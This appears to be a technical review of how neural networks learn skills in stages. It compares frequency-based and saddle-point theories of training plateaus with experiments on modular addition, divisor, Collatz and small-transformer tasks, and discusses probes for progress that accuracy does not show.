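Suppose that four skills have frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and that the network learns the first after 100 updates. It learns the others after 200, 400 and 800 updates in the quantization model, and after 200, 300 and 400 in the domino model.

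The difference comes from how the optimizer updates the weights. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill improves slowly, but a common one doesn't block it. SignGD moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. When a common and a rare skill require opposite changes to a weight, the weight moves in the direction that improves the common one. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient shrinks, and the rare skill determines the direction of almost every weight. The rare skill then improves as fast as the common one did.

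Charton's models were trained with Adam, a common method whose behaviour in Liu and colleagues' simulations lay between these two. When Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a small network on two tasks, one ten times as common as the other, the rare task took only about twice as long to learn. They also trained networks on 500 odd-or-even subtasks. If the frequency of the *i*-th subtask is proportional to *i*^−1.4, doubling the training time should reduce the loss by 18 percent according to the quantization model and by 24 percent according to the domino model. Across the frequency distributions they tried, the loss of the networks with the best settings mostly fell at a rate between the two predictions.

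The primes that GCD models learn late allow a rough comparison with the arithmetic tasks. Both numbers in a random pair are multiples of *d* with probability 1/*d*², so the quantization model predicts a learning time proportional to *d*². The domino model predicts equal gaps. The table uses the epoch at which each model learned its first late GCD to calculate when it should have learned the others:

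| Base | Late GCDs (epoch learned) | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,187 | 2 (86), 4 (315), 5 (650) | 344, 538 | 172, 258 |
| 2,025 | 2 (217), 4 (493), 8 (832) | 868, 3,472 | 434, 651 |
| 4,913 | 2 (54), 3 (138), 4 (648), 5 (873) | 122, 216, 338 | 108, 162, 216 |

The quantization model's predictions are close to the results in base 2,187, and the domino model's are closer in base 2,025. In base 4,913, both predict fairly well when the transformer learns 3, but it learned 4 and 5 much later than either predicts. The order in base 30 is a bigger problem for both, because the transformer learned 25 long before 8, although multiples of 8 are about ten times as common.

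Both theories fail even more clearly on the Collatz models trained with a frequency of *k* proportional to 1/*k*. The share of inputs ending in 001 fell from 25 to 15 percent, so according to the quantization model this class should have taken about 1.7 times as long to learn. These models trained for twice as long as those in the main experiment, so all of them should have learned it. In the domino model, the most common class is learned first and takes no longer when it becomes less common. But the odd-base models scored close to zero, which neither theory predicts.

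Both theories describe skills that a network can learn independently, and the 500 odd-or-even subtasks were designed to be independent. Michaud and colleagues recognised that some real skills might depend on others, which a network has to learn first, and Liu and colleagues extended their own theory to cover such cases.

### What the model has learned already

Liu and colleagues tested one kind of dependence by training a small network on three problems about a string of bits. The first was whether bits 1 and 2 contain an odd or even number of ones, the second was the same question for bits 3 and 4, and the third was the same question for all four bits. A network could solve the third by combining the answers to the first two. All three problems were equally common. The network started to improve on the third just after it had mastered the other two.

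To test whether this happened only because a four-bit problem is harder, Liu and colleagues replaced the third problem with one about bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but can't use the first two answers. The network learned this problem much later than the original. So earlier skills can speed up the learning of a later one even when frequency and difficulty stay the same. In simulations, they also showed that a strict chain of such dependencies can make the most common skill the last one to be learned.

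GCD models benefit from earlier learning because they can combine each new prime power with the divisors they have already learned. The evidence that earlier learning helps is weaker in the Collatz task, where models behave as if they learned one more bit at a time. Learning the third bit may be easier for a model that has already learned the second, but frequency and difficulty would also predict this order.

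In an experiment with random number generators, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) controlled what a transformer had seen before. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* describes their work on permuted congruential generators, a type that the Python library NumPy uses by default. Like a linear congruential generator, each one repeatedly multiplies a hidden number by *a*, adds *c* and takes the remainder after dividing by *m*. It then scrambles the bits of the hidden number and outputs only some of them. The transformer has to predict the next output from the previous ones, for values of *a* and *c* that did not appear in training.

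When the modulus *m* was 2²⁰, a transformer trained from random weights was still stuck after 75,000 updates. Even after seeing more than 600 outputs of a sequence, it predicted the next one correctly only 4 percent of the time. When Tao and Barkeshli started instead from a model they had already trained with a modulus of 2¹⁸, it skipped the long plateau and reached a much higher accuracy. Mixing in sequences with a smaller modulus also helped a model that started from random weights, though less. These sequences made up 1 percent of the data at first, and their share then fell to zero.

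The model doesn't seem to need to master the smaller generator first, as a separate class. In experiments with a modulus of 2¹⁸, adding a few sequences with a modulus of 2¹⁶ helped even when the model never learned to predict them. For a modulus of 2²⁰, adding sequences with a modulus of 2¹⁶ helped, but adding the more similar sequences with a modulus of 2¹⁸ made little difference.

Tao and Barkeshli found a possible reason in the models' token embeddings. A trained model groups outputs whose bits have similar patterns of zeros, wherever the pattern starts in the number. This suits a generator that rotates the bits before it produces an output. The same grouping appears with small and large moduli, so a model can reuse it. During training, the embeddings settled before the later layers. In a model that had already trained on a smaller modulus, the embeddings were close to their final values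 almost from the start.

The paper describes training on smaller moduli as necessary, but its experiments show only that it was necessary for leaving the plateau within 75,000 updates. A model trained from random weights might have left the plateau later.

Models don't always need an earlier stage to reach the next one. Tao and colleagues trained models on sequences that soon repeat, which a model can continue by copying, and on longer ones, for which it has to work out the rule. The models learned to copy first, and their accuracy on the long sequences jumped much later. But models trained only on the long sequences could still learn the rule.

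A similar experiment could test the Collatz models. If researchers left out every number ending in 001 and a model still learned those ending in 1011, the first class would not be a prerequisite for the second. The experiments with more long loops don't settle this, because the odd-base models learned neither class.

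## Why does training stall and then jump?

Training stalls when a network's weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. In ordinary gradient descent, updates shrink with the gradient, so the weights barely move. However, the part of the network that will bring the next improvement grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it can become a thousand times larger while having almost no effect on the output, and then finish growing quickly. Researchers have proved this for simple networks, and parts of the explanation also hold for small transformers, but nobody has yet derived the classes of the divisor and Collatz tasks from it.

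### Two weights and one target

The smallest network that behaves this way has two weights, *u* and *v*, and multiplies its input by one and then the other. Suppose the right answer is always *s* times the input. The network then has to bring the product *a* = *uv* to the target *s*. With the loss ½(*s* − *a*)² and very small updates, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s-a), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s-a)$$

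The rate for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. When both are close to zero, both move slowly, however large the error is. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and the product changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (u^2+v^2)(s-a) = 2a\,(s-a)$$

Saxe and colleagues derived and solved this equation. The product first grows exponentially from its starting value *a*₀, then slows down as it approaches *s*. It reaches half the target at

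$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

Now suppose that a network has three such parts, with the targets 4, 2 and 1, and trains them together. The table gives the times at which each part reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent of its target:

| Target *s* | Starting from 0.001: 10%, 50%, 90% | Starting from 0.000001: 10%, 50%, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76, 1.04, 1.31 | 1.63, 1.90, 2.17 |
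| 2 | 1.35, 1.90, 2.45 | 3.08, 3.63, 4.18 |
| 1 | 2.35, 3.45, 4.55 | 5.81, 6.91, 8.01 |

The network learns the part with the largest target first, and the total loss falls from 10.5 to 2.5, then to 0.5 and finally to 0. When the products start from 0.001, each step begins about when the previous one ends. When they start from 0.000001, clear plateaus separate the steps. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes (ln 9)/*s* in both cases, so a smaller start lengthens only the wait before it. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for larger linear networks, which only multiply and add. If the weights start at a small size ρ, the network stays near each saddle point for a time proportional to ln(1/ρ), then moves to the next one in a time that does not depend on ρ.

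In this example, a part's gradient is zero when both its weights are zero or when it has reached its target. Each of the three parts can be in either state, so the whole gradient is zero at eight points. One is the full solution. The other seven are saddle points, because at least one part still has both weights at zero, and the loss falls if both those weights increase but rises if one increases and the other decreases. Training passes close to only three of the seven, where the network has learned nothing, only the part with target 4, or only the parts with targets 4 and 2.

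The first plateau can last much longer when more layers start with small weights. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* shows that if two layers start with weights of small size ε, the plateau's length is proportional to ln(1/ε). If three or more layers do, its length is proportional to 1/ε^(*r* − 2), where *r* is the number of those layers. For ε = 0.001, leaving out constant factors, that is about 7 for two layers and 1,000 for three.

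This difference matters for the late primes in the divisor task. In base 1,000, Charton's model stayed on a plateau for about 100 epochs and then learned a GCD of 3 in five epochs. Treating its accuracy as the product *a* is only a rough comparison, but it gives a sense of scale. For the plateau to last 20 times as long as the rise, two weights would have to start with a product about 10³⁹ times smaller than their target. For the same ratio, three weights in a row with a target of 1 would only have to start at about 0.024 each. So although two weights illustrate a plateau well, they don't give a good model of how abrupt the real jumps are.

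### One neuron, kernel or attention head at a time

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general explanation of why real networks pass through simple solutions one by one, even though they have many weights that can all change together. It divides a layer into units, which are neurons in an ordinary layer, kernels in a convolutional layer (small filters applied at every position of the input), and attention heads in a transformer (components that combine information from selected tokens). In this paper, a solution is simple if a network with few units can produce it.

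Every wide network can represent the solutions of narrower ones. Suppose a network with one unit has reached its lowest possible loss, and we add a second unit whose weights are all zero. If such a unit produces no output, the network's answers stay the same. The gradient of the loss with respect to the new unit's weights is also zero, for the same reason as in the two-weight example. But two units can usually reach a lower loss than one, so the loss can still fall in some direction, and the wider network is at a saddle point.

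Zhang and colleagues also show that some patterns in the weights persist during training. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they remain identical and the network keeps behaving as if it had one unit fewer. Training can follow a path that preserves such a pattern from a solution with one unit to a solution with two, and so on. The researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and they found two reasons why training stays close to these paths.

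In linear networks, training stalls and then jumps because some patterns in the data are stronger than others. The weights for each pattern grow exponentially, and they grow faster for stronger patterns. Suppose three patterns have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and all weights start near 0.001. When the weights for the strongest pattern reach about 1, the weights for the other two are still only about 0.03 and 0.006. At that point the network is almost the same as one that represents only the strongest pattern.

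In simplified attention layers, training stalls and then jumps because of the random starting weights. A head grows faster the larger it already is, roughly as d*w*/d*t* = *w*², where *w* is its size. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has reached only about 0.08. The first head started about 10 percent larger and is now about twelve times as large.

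Simulations confirmed that the two cases respond differently to changes in pattern strength and number of units. When Zhang and colleagues made all the patterns equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the one at the start, but the attention model kept its plateaus. Adding more units shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because the starting values of the leading heads were closer together, but made little difference in the linear network.

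The theory applies only when the starting weights already make the network behave almost like a narrower one. Very small weights meet this condition. Large random weights don't, and with them the loss usually falls without clear stages. Small weights are not enough for every network, though. In networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function, the weights start by growing in a single direction, but this doesn't generally lead to a one-neuron solution. The plateaus also depend on what the network outputs. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* proves that when the output is a single number, several features of the target can leave the first saddle point together.

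Zhang and colleagues proved that the saddle points exist in deep networks too, including those with standard attention. But their analysis of how training moves between these points covers only two-layer networks, very small updates and squared error. For the attention model, it also requires a simplified layer without softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions.

### A predictable order in modular addition

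Of the tasks these theories cover, modular addition is the closest to the divisor and Collatz tasks. The answer is the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes each neuron as dormant or active. Dormant neurons are too small to affect the output, but they slowly turn towards the direction that would reduce the remaining error most. Once a neuron is large enough to affect the output, it grows quickly and the loss drops. The active neurons then settle, and the dormant ones turn towards whatever would most reduce the error that is left.

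Kunin and colleagues used this description to predict the order in which a two-layer network learns to add modulo 20. They represented each number by a shifted copy of a fixed template of 20 values. The template was the sum of three waves of different frequencies, with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves from largest to smallest. According to the theory, each drop in the loss is proportional to the square of the wave's size, which gives drops of 5, 1.25 and about 0.31. The minimum wait before each drop is inversely proportional to the cube of the size, if the dormant neurons are equally large at the start of each wait.

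In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extended the result to longer calculations and to operations whose order matters, such as rotating and reflecting a triangle. The network again learns one component of the problem at a time, and the way the inputs are written determines which components it learns first.

A theory of the divisor task would need a result like this, since the base changes the order there too. But the order in modular addition comes from a template the researchers chose. If every number has its own symbol instead, all the waves have the same size and the formula no longer ranks them. Marchetti and colleagues also assume a two-layer network, starting weights that are almost zero, and updates that use every possible input at once.

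### Simple terms that open the way to harder ones

An earlier theory explains why a network might need one skill before it can find the next. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions of a string of numbers that are each +1 or −1. One of their examples was the product of the first ten numbers in a string of 30. Another was the sum

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

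A five-layer network made no progress on the product alone, but the same network learned the sum almost perfectly, even though the sum contains the product as its last term. It learned the terms of the sum in order, from the shortest to the longest.

The product is hard to learn because there are about 30 million ways to choose ten positions out of 30, and a network that has found nine of the right positions still predicts the product no better than chance. In the sum, each term lets the network reduce its error by finding one more position. Once it has learned the term with nine factors, it only has to choose one of the 21 remaining positions to learn the term with ten.

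A function has the staircase property if every term with two or more factors contains another term of the function with exactly one factor fewer. The coefficients must also not be too large or too small. Abbe and colleagues proved that a suitable network can learn such functions efficiently, but in the proof, unlike in their experiment, they trained the network one layer at a time. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes later work that allows steps of more than one factor. The largest number of factors the network has to add at once then determines how long training takes.

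Binary endings form a staircase if the model can read the bits directly. Write a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1, and let *x* and *y* be the second and third bits from the right of an odd number. The number ends in 111 exactly when both are −1, and the formula

$$\frac{(1-x)(1-y)}{4} = \frac{1 - x - y + xy}{4}$$

equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The product *xy* comes with the single terms *x* and *y*, so each bit is useful before the model can combine them. The same is true of longer endings. This fits the order in which Collatz models behave as if they learned one more bit at a time.

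The theory doesn't explain how models start learning in odd bases, where even the second bit from the right depends on all the digits together. In base 57, for example, six of a number's seven digits reveal almost nothing about that bit. This resembles the lone product, except that the model doesn't have to learn which digits matter. The theory therefore fits the greater difficulty of odd bases, but not the fact that most odd-base models still learn several endings.

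### Plateaus in small transformers

For some transformers, researchers can show which simple solution corresponds to each plateau. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) trained transformers on sequences of tokens. Each sequence followed a different random rule, which set the probabilities for the next token based on the previous three. The model had to work out the rule from the earlier tokens in the sequence.

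A crude way to predict the next token is to choose whichever token has been most common so far. A better way is to count only what followed earlier occurrences of the latest token, and the best is to count what followed those of the latest three. During training, the test loss plateaued at the levels these counting methods reach, in order from the shortest context to the longest.

Varre and colleagues proved that the gradient almost vanishes at the solutions that use shorter contexts. Suppose that the next token is B 90 percent of the time after the tokens X and A, but only 10 percent of the time after Y and A, and that both contexts are equally common. A model that uses only the latest token, A, does best by giving B a probability of 50 percent, which is 40 points too low after X and A and 40 points too high after Y and A. If a small change in any weight affects the prediction equally in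 both contexts, the gradients from the two errors cancel out, so the model stays where it is even though using the longer context would improve its predictions.

The proof covers a simplified two-layer attention model, and the gradient is exactly zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. It shows that the model can stall at these solutions, but not that training must reach them or how long it takes to leave them.

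A similar cancellation could explain the plateaus in the divisor task, where a model gives the same answer to all pairs in a group. If its weights can only affect the group as a whole, it can do no better than give each GCD a probability equal to its share of the group. This idea makes a prediction about the loss. Both numbers in a random pair are multiples of 3 with probability 1/9, so learning to recognise these pairs should lower the lowest achievable loss by

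$$-\tfrac{1}{9}\ln\tfrac{1}{9} - \tfrac{8}{9}\ln\tfrac{8}{9} \approx 0.35$$

for each answer, added up over its tokens. For multiples of 7 the reduction is only about 0.10. Comparing the loss on successive plateaus with such values would be a simple test. The argument doesn't transfer as easily to the Collatz task, where each input in a group has a different answer.

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) followed individual attention heads through such stages. In their task, the next token depended on the previous 12 tokens, in three groups of four, and more recent groups had more influence. A transformer with three heads could solve the task by using one head for each group.

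At first, all three heads learned to attend to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. To check that the predictions changed in the same way, the researchers also trained models that could use only the last four, eight or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of the four-token model first, then the eight-token model, and finally the 12-token model.

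Several variations of the experiment support the idea that these stages come from saddle points:

- When the attention weights of all the heads started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the model never got past the first group. This is what Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts for identical units.
- When all three groups had the same influence, there were two stages instead of three. The model learned one group first and then the other two together.
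- Smaller random starting weights slowed learning down.
- With too few training sequences, the model did not reach the later stages.

The stages also appeared with different optimizers. Yüksel and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the task has similar stages when trained with very small updates and squared error. Gopalani and Hu (2025) also found evidence that attention is the slow part. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, they changed the length of plateaus in small transformers by intervening directly on attention.

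### An optimizer that learns everything at once

If plateaus occur because small gradients cause small updates, an optimizer whose update size doesn't depend on the gradient's size should remove them. Muon, which some developers now use for language models, comes close. It splits the update of a weight matrix into separate directions and gives them all the same size.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon. In linear networks, this method learns all patterns at the same speed and does not pass near the saddle points. The time needed to learn a pattern of strength *s* is proportional to √*s*, so the weakest pattern is fully learned first, whereas ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest first. In a simplified attention model, spectral gradient descent also learns all the heads together, while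 ordinary gradient descent learns them one by one.

These results are for updates that use all the training data. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) showed that small batches of examples can restore the sequence. A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. If the true gradient is tiny compared with the noise, the estimate may have the right sign only 51 percent of the time. The steps then mostly cancel out, and the weight advances at 2 percent of full speed. Doubling the gradient raises these figures to about 52 percent and 4 percent, so on average the speed is again proportional to the gradient.

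We can apply their equations to the three parts from the first example. The table gives the time at which each part reaches half its target, starting from 0.001. The units of time differ between the columns, so only the order and the ratios within a column are meaningful:

| Target *s* | Gradient descent | Spectral descent, all data | Spectral descent, strong batch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 0.87 |
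| 2 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.68 | 1.70 |

Noise restores the original order, but the stages are closer together than with gradient descent, and there is no long wait at the start. When Jacobs and Burkholz trained a network to reconstruct a matrix, small batches produced much clearer delays than this, which they suggest is because their model of the noise is too simple. They also show that extra layers strengthen the separation between stages. In vision and language models, smaller batches led to internal representations that used fewer independent directions. This fits the theory but is less direct evidence than seeing the stages themselves.

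Learning everything at once can make a network generalise less well. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, using only some of the possible pairs. With ordinary gradient descent on small batches, the network also handled pairs it had never seen. With spectral gradient descent, it memorised the training pairs, even though it was also trained on batches, so batch noise does not always undo the optimizer's effect.

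The same issue affects how far the saddle-point theories apply to Charton's models. Their optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Without noise, a small gradient would not slow a weight down much, so most of the wait in the two-weight example would disappear. Yet Charton's models plateau for hundreds of epochs. Batch noise may be part of the reason, since a rare class contributes only a weak signal to each batch. Training the same models with Adam and Muon at several batch sizes would test this.

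### What a theory of the arithmetic classes would have to predict

None of these theories derives the Collatz or divisor classes from the transformer's design and training data. They explain why a network might learn separate parts in sequence, but those parts come from the mathematics of a simpler task. The parts are patterns with known strengths in linear networks, contexts of different lengths in Varre and colleagues' task, and waves in modular addition. Nobody has shown what the corresponding parts are in a four-layer encoder that receives a number's digits in base 27.

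*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that researchers have not yet fully established the link between saddle points and the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers. Another review, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), argues that in larger networks, noise and the combined effect of very many weights obscure the simple pattern or replace it.

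A successful derivation for the Collatz task would have to start from the digits and arrive at binary endings, even in odd bases. It would also have to explain why Charton and Narayanan's models learn the pair (2, 1) before the equally common (1, 2), and predict where each model stops, from the first level in base 3 to the sixth in base 33.

For divisors, the base should determine the order in which the model learns them. The theory would have to predict when each step in base 30 occurs, and how much sooner the last step comes if the training data contain a few more large divisors. It would also have to account for chance, because two of Charton's models in base 2,401 learned 2 and 3 in opposite orders. It should therefore give the probability of each order and the spread of the waiting times.

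Predicting the effect of changed training data would be the hardest test for a theory, because the theory can't be fitted to the results in advance. Frequency-based theories already fail this test, because they can't explain why odd-base Collatz models learned no class once long loops became more common. A theory based on saddle points would have to show that this change removes the path to the first class or extends the first plateau beyond the 600 million examples these models received.

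## Does a network learn a class before its accuracy rises?

Parts of a transformer often improve while its accuracy and loss stay flat, which researchers call hidden progress. They have seen wave patterns, carry digits and attention patterns develop before the answers improved, and the trained networks depend on these features. There is less evidence that a network learns a whole input class this way. A probe can often identify an input's class from the activations while the network still can't compute the answer, and sometimes before any training.

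The saddle-point theories predict hidden progress, because in them the weights grow many times over while the output barely changes. Researchers have looked for this progress in several tasks.

### Waves in modular addition

The best-known case is a form of grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using a fixed 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these pairs, but it took about 10,000 updates to get nearly all the others right.

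The researchers worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. To add *a* and *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* a score close to

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where *k* takes the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and α sets the strength of each wave. If *c* is the right remainder, all five cosines equal 1. For a wrong answer the waves are out of step and partly cancel. Removing any of the five waves from the scores raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent.

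Nanda and colleagues then used the five waves to measure progress at earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss when only these waves are kept in the scores. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only these waves are removed, so it is low if the network relies on memorised answers and high if it relies on the waves.

| Updates | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
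|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Over 8,000 updates, the network moved from memorised answers to the waves, but the ordinary losses showed almost no sign of this change. Test loss dropped when weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages of grokking in two-layer networks, where weight decay removes the waves that the network doesn't need.

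Researchers can calculate these measures only after training, because they depend on the waves that the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues add that they can't predict when the jump will come. Their result also doesn't transfer directly to staged learning on fresh examples, where there are no memorised answers to remove. When they used enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a delay.

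### Reading parity in a Collatz model

Gomezjurado Gonzalez looked for progress that accuracy does not show in models trained to apply the Collatz rule once. The first version of the study, from April 2026, used integers up to 10,000, mostly in base 8. After 2,000 updates, a probe on the encoder's activations classified inputs as even or odd with 99.7 percent accuracy. The model's exact-match accuracy was only 38 percent at that point, and its late jump came around update 44,000. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concluded that the encoder has the information early and that the decoder takes a long time to learn to use it.

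The probe result is weak evidence for this conclusion, because in base 8 the last three bits, including parity, depend only on the last digit, and a probe can recover them even from an untrained encoder. The fourth bit from the end is more informative because it depends on the second-to-last digit. A probe for this bit started at 67.6 percent accuracy and reached about 96 percent only around update 130,000. Gomezjurado Gonzalez describes this as learning from coarse to fine, but the slow learning begins with the first bit that the last digit doesn't determine.

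Recognising an odd number is easier than computing 3*n* + 1. Even and odd numbers are two input classes in this task, each with half of the inputs. An accuracy of 38 percent could mean that the model gets 76 percent of even inputs right and no odd ones.

Even inputs are easier because halving needs little information from other digits. If *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the digit of *n* in position *i*, counting from the right, and the base *b* is even, the digit of *n*/2 in that position is

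$$e_i = \left\lfloor \frac{d_i}{2} \right\rfloor + \frac{b}{2}\,(d_{i+1} \bmod 2)$$

For example, 80 is 120 in base 8. Halving the 2 gives 1, and the odd digit to its left adds 4, so the result is 50 in base 8, or 40 in base 10. Computing 3*n* + 1 is harder because a carry can pass through several digits. The model learned the even inputs first, so at least part of the plateau looks like staged learning, in which the model can distinguish two classes but has mostly learned to answer only one.

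### Exchanging encoders and decoders

To find out which half of the model causes the delay, Gomezjurado Gonzalez combined parts from different points in training. A new decoder paired with a trained, frozen encoder reached 70 percent accuracy at update 24,000, while a model that trained both parts from scratch needed 66,000 updates. A decoder can therefore learn its part in far fewer than 66,000 updates when the encoder is already trained.

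A fully trained decoder got worse during training when it was paired with a new encoder. A good decoder is therefore not enough, probably because it relies on activations in the form its original encoder produced.

Another experiment kept the trained encoder but reset the decoder to its weights from update 2,000. Training only this decoder raised accuracy immediately, to 91.9 percent by update 22,000 and 97.6 percent in the end. Training both parts from scratch gave 86.1 percent. The decoder's early weights therefore did not prevent it from learning quickly.

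Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tested whether the decoder used the parity information that the probe had found. Removing the probe's direction from the activations lowered accuracy by as much as 8.2 percentage points at update 18,000, just before that model's accuracy jumped, but by only 0.3 points by update 22,000. The decoder therefore used this direction during at least part of the plateau, and the smaller drop suggests that it later relied on other information.

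However, these results fit a slow encoder at least as well as a slow decoder. The models that learned quickly had a fully trained encoder, not the encoder from update 2,000. If the early encoder had contained what the decoder needed, a fully trained one should have made little difference, but it saved 42,000 updates. A better test would freeze the encoder at update 2,000 and train only the decoder. If accuracy then rose as quickly as it did with a fully trained encoder, that would show that the encoder had what the decoder needed by update 2,000.

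There is some evidence that the decoder matters too. With encoders of the same size, a model with a one-layer decoder reached 80 percent accuracy on odd inputs after 44,000 updates, while one with a four-layer decoder took 102,000.

The gain in final accuracy did not hold up when Gomezjurado Gonzalez repeated the experiments with different training data:

| What was trained | Main run (percent correct) | First repeat | Second repeat |
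|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts from scratch | 86.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| New decoder, finished encoder | 92.4 | 54.4 | 93.6 |
| Decoder from update 2,000, finished encoder | 97.6 | 62.0 | 95.9 |

Ordinary training ended with the highest accuracy in both repeats, so the evidence for the faster start is stronger than the evidence for the higher final score, although one of the repeats with a new decoder ended well below 70 percent.

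Encoders also transferred poorly between tasks. A new Collatz decoder reached only 9.5 percent accuracy with an encoder trained on greatest common divisors. A new divisor decoder reached 63.2 percent with a Collatz encoder, compared with 72.6 percent for a divisor model trained from scratch. Both tasks can use the last digits of a number, so a decoder apparently needs more than easily readable remainders to learn. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the divisor encoder learned to read two numbers and the Collatz encoder only one.

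### Fifteen bases and a small training set

The first version of the study also compared 15 bases after 500,000 updates:

| Bases | All inputs (percent correct) | Even inputs | Odd inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 18, 24, 36, 48 | 93.7 to 99.8 | 97.4 to 99.9 | 90.0 to 100 |
| 4, 8, 16, 32 | 93.6 to 99.2 | 99.7 to 99.9 | 87.3 to 98.7 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 9 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 95.2 |
| 27 | 92.4 | 98.8 | 85.9 |
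| 3 | 45.8 | 33.4 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gomezjurado Gonzalez argues that bases divisible by both 2 and 3 make the decoder's task easier, because halving depends on neighbouring digits and the carries in 3*n* + 1 end sooner. The four best scores fit this explanation, but base 48 did worse than bases 4 and 10. Output length also affects the comparison. If a model gets each digit right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets 94 percent of three-digit answers right but only 75 percent of 14-digit ones.

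The base 2 model's accuracy reached 56 percent at update 16,000 and then fell to zero. Between two checkpoints, its encoder's activations went from varying along about five independent directions to varying along only one. Base 2 itself can't be the cause, because the long-step model in base 2 reached about 98 percent accuracy.

The amount of training data is a more likely cause. The one-step experiments used 5,000 of the 10,000 integers for testing, leaving at most 5,000 for training, compared with about 300 million examples for the long-step models. Gomezjurado Gonzalez writes that the base 2 model memorised "its 1,000 training examples". In the later version of the study, the long delay in base 8 occurs only when the training set has too few different integers. The plateau in the first version was therefore probably grokking on a small training set, and it provides little evidence about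 what long-step models contain during their plateaus.

The mix of training examples also affected accuracy. When training left out odd numbers whose carries continued for more than two steps, accuracy on odd inputs stopped at 38.3 percent. A model can therefore recognise all odd numbers but learn to answer only some of them correctly. Adding more numbers with long carries reduced accuracy on even inputs to 26.9 percent, while accuracy on odd inputs was 91.5 percent.

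### Quiet features

Experiments without repeated training examples give stronger evidence of hidden progress. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a graph (a set of points joined by lines). On six of the tasks, the loss barely fell over a wide range as the training budget grew, then dropped rapidly. The same pattern appeared within individual training runs.

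The researchers used probes to look for intermediate results of the standard algorithms. They call a result a quiet feature if a probe can read it before the loss drops. One quiet feature in the addition task was the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column's sum is too large for one digit. Another, in breadth-first search, which visits the points nearest the start first, was the queue of points still to explore. The researchers ran the same probes on models with random weights to check that training had produced these features.

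Binary addition shows why such a feature can leave the loss unchanged. If *x* and *y* are the two input bits in a column and *c* is the carry into it, the output bit is

$$z = (x + y + c) \bmod 2$$

For random inputs, *z* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given only the carry, or only the carry and one input bit. The loss on *z* therefore stays at ln 2, about 0.69, until the network combines the carry and both input bits. The only exception is the last output bit, which equals the final carry. Naidu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that some parts of a solution bring little benefit until the rest are in place.

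Naidu and colleagues also tested whether the models needed the quiet features. As in the parity experiment, they removed the direction that a probe used, but they compared the result with removing a random direction. In their 2026 version, removing the carry lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points more than the random removal for 16-bit addition, and by 75 points more for 64-bit addition. Removing the queue lowered accuracy by 44 points more than the random removal.

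For 16-bit addition, a probe can find one of the input bits in the activations, but the model doesn't need it in that form, because removing it had no effect on accuracy. For 32-bit addition, removing it lowered accuracy by 93 points.

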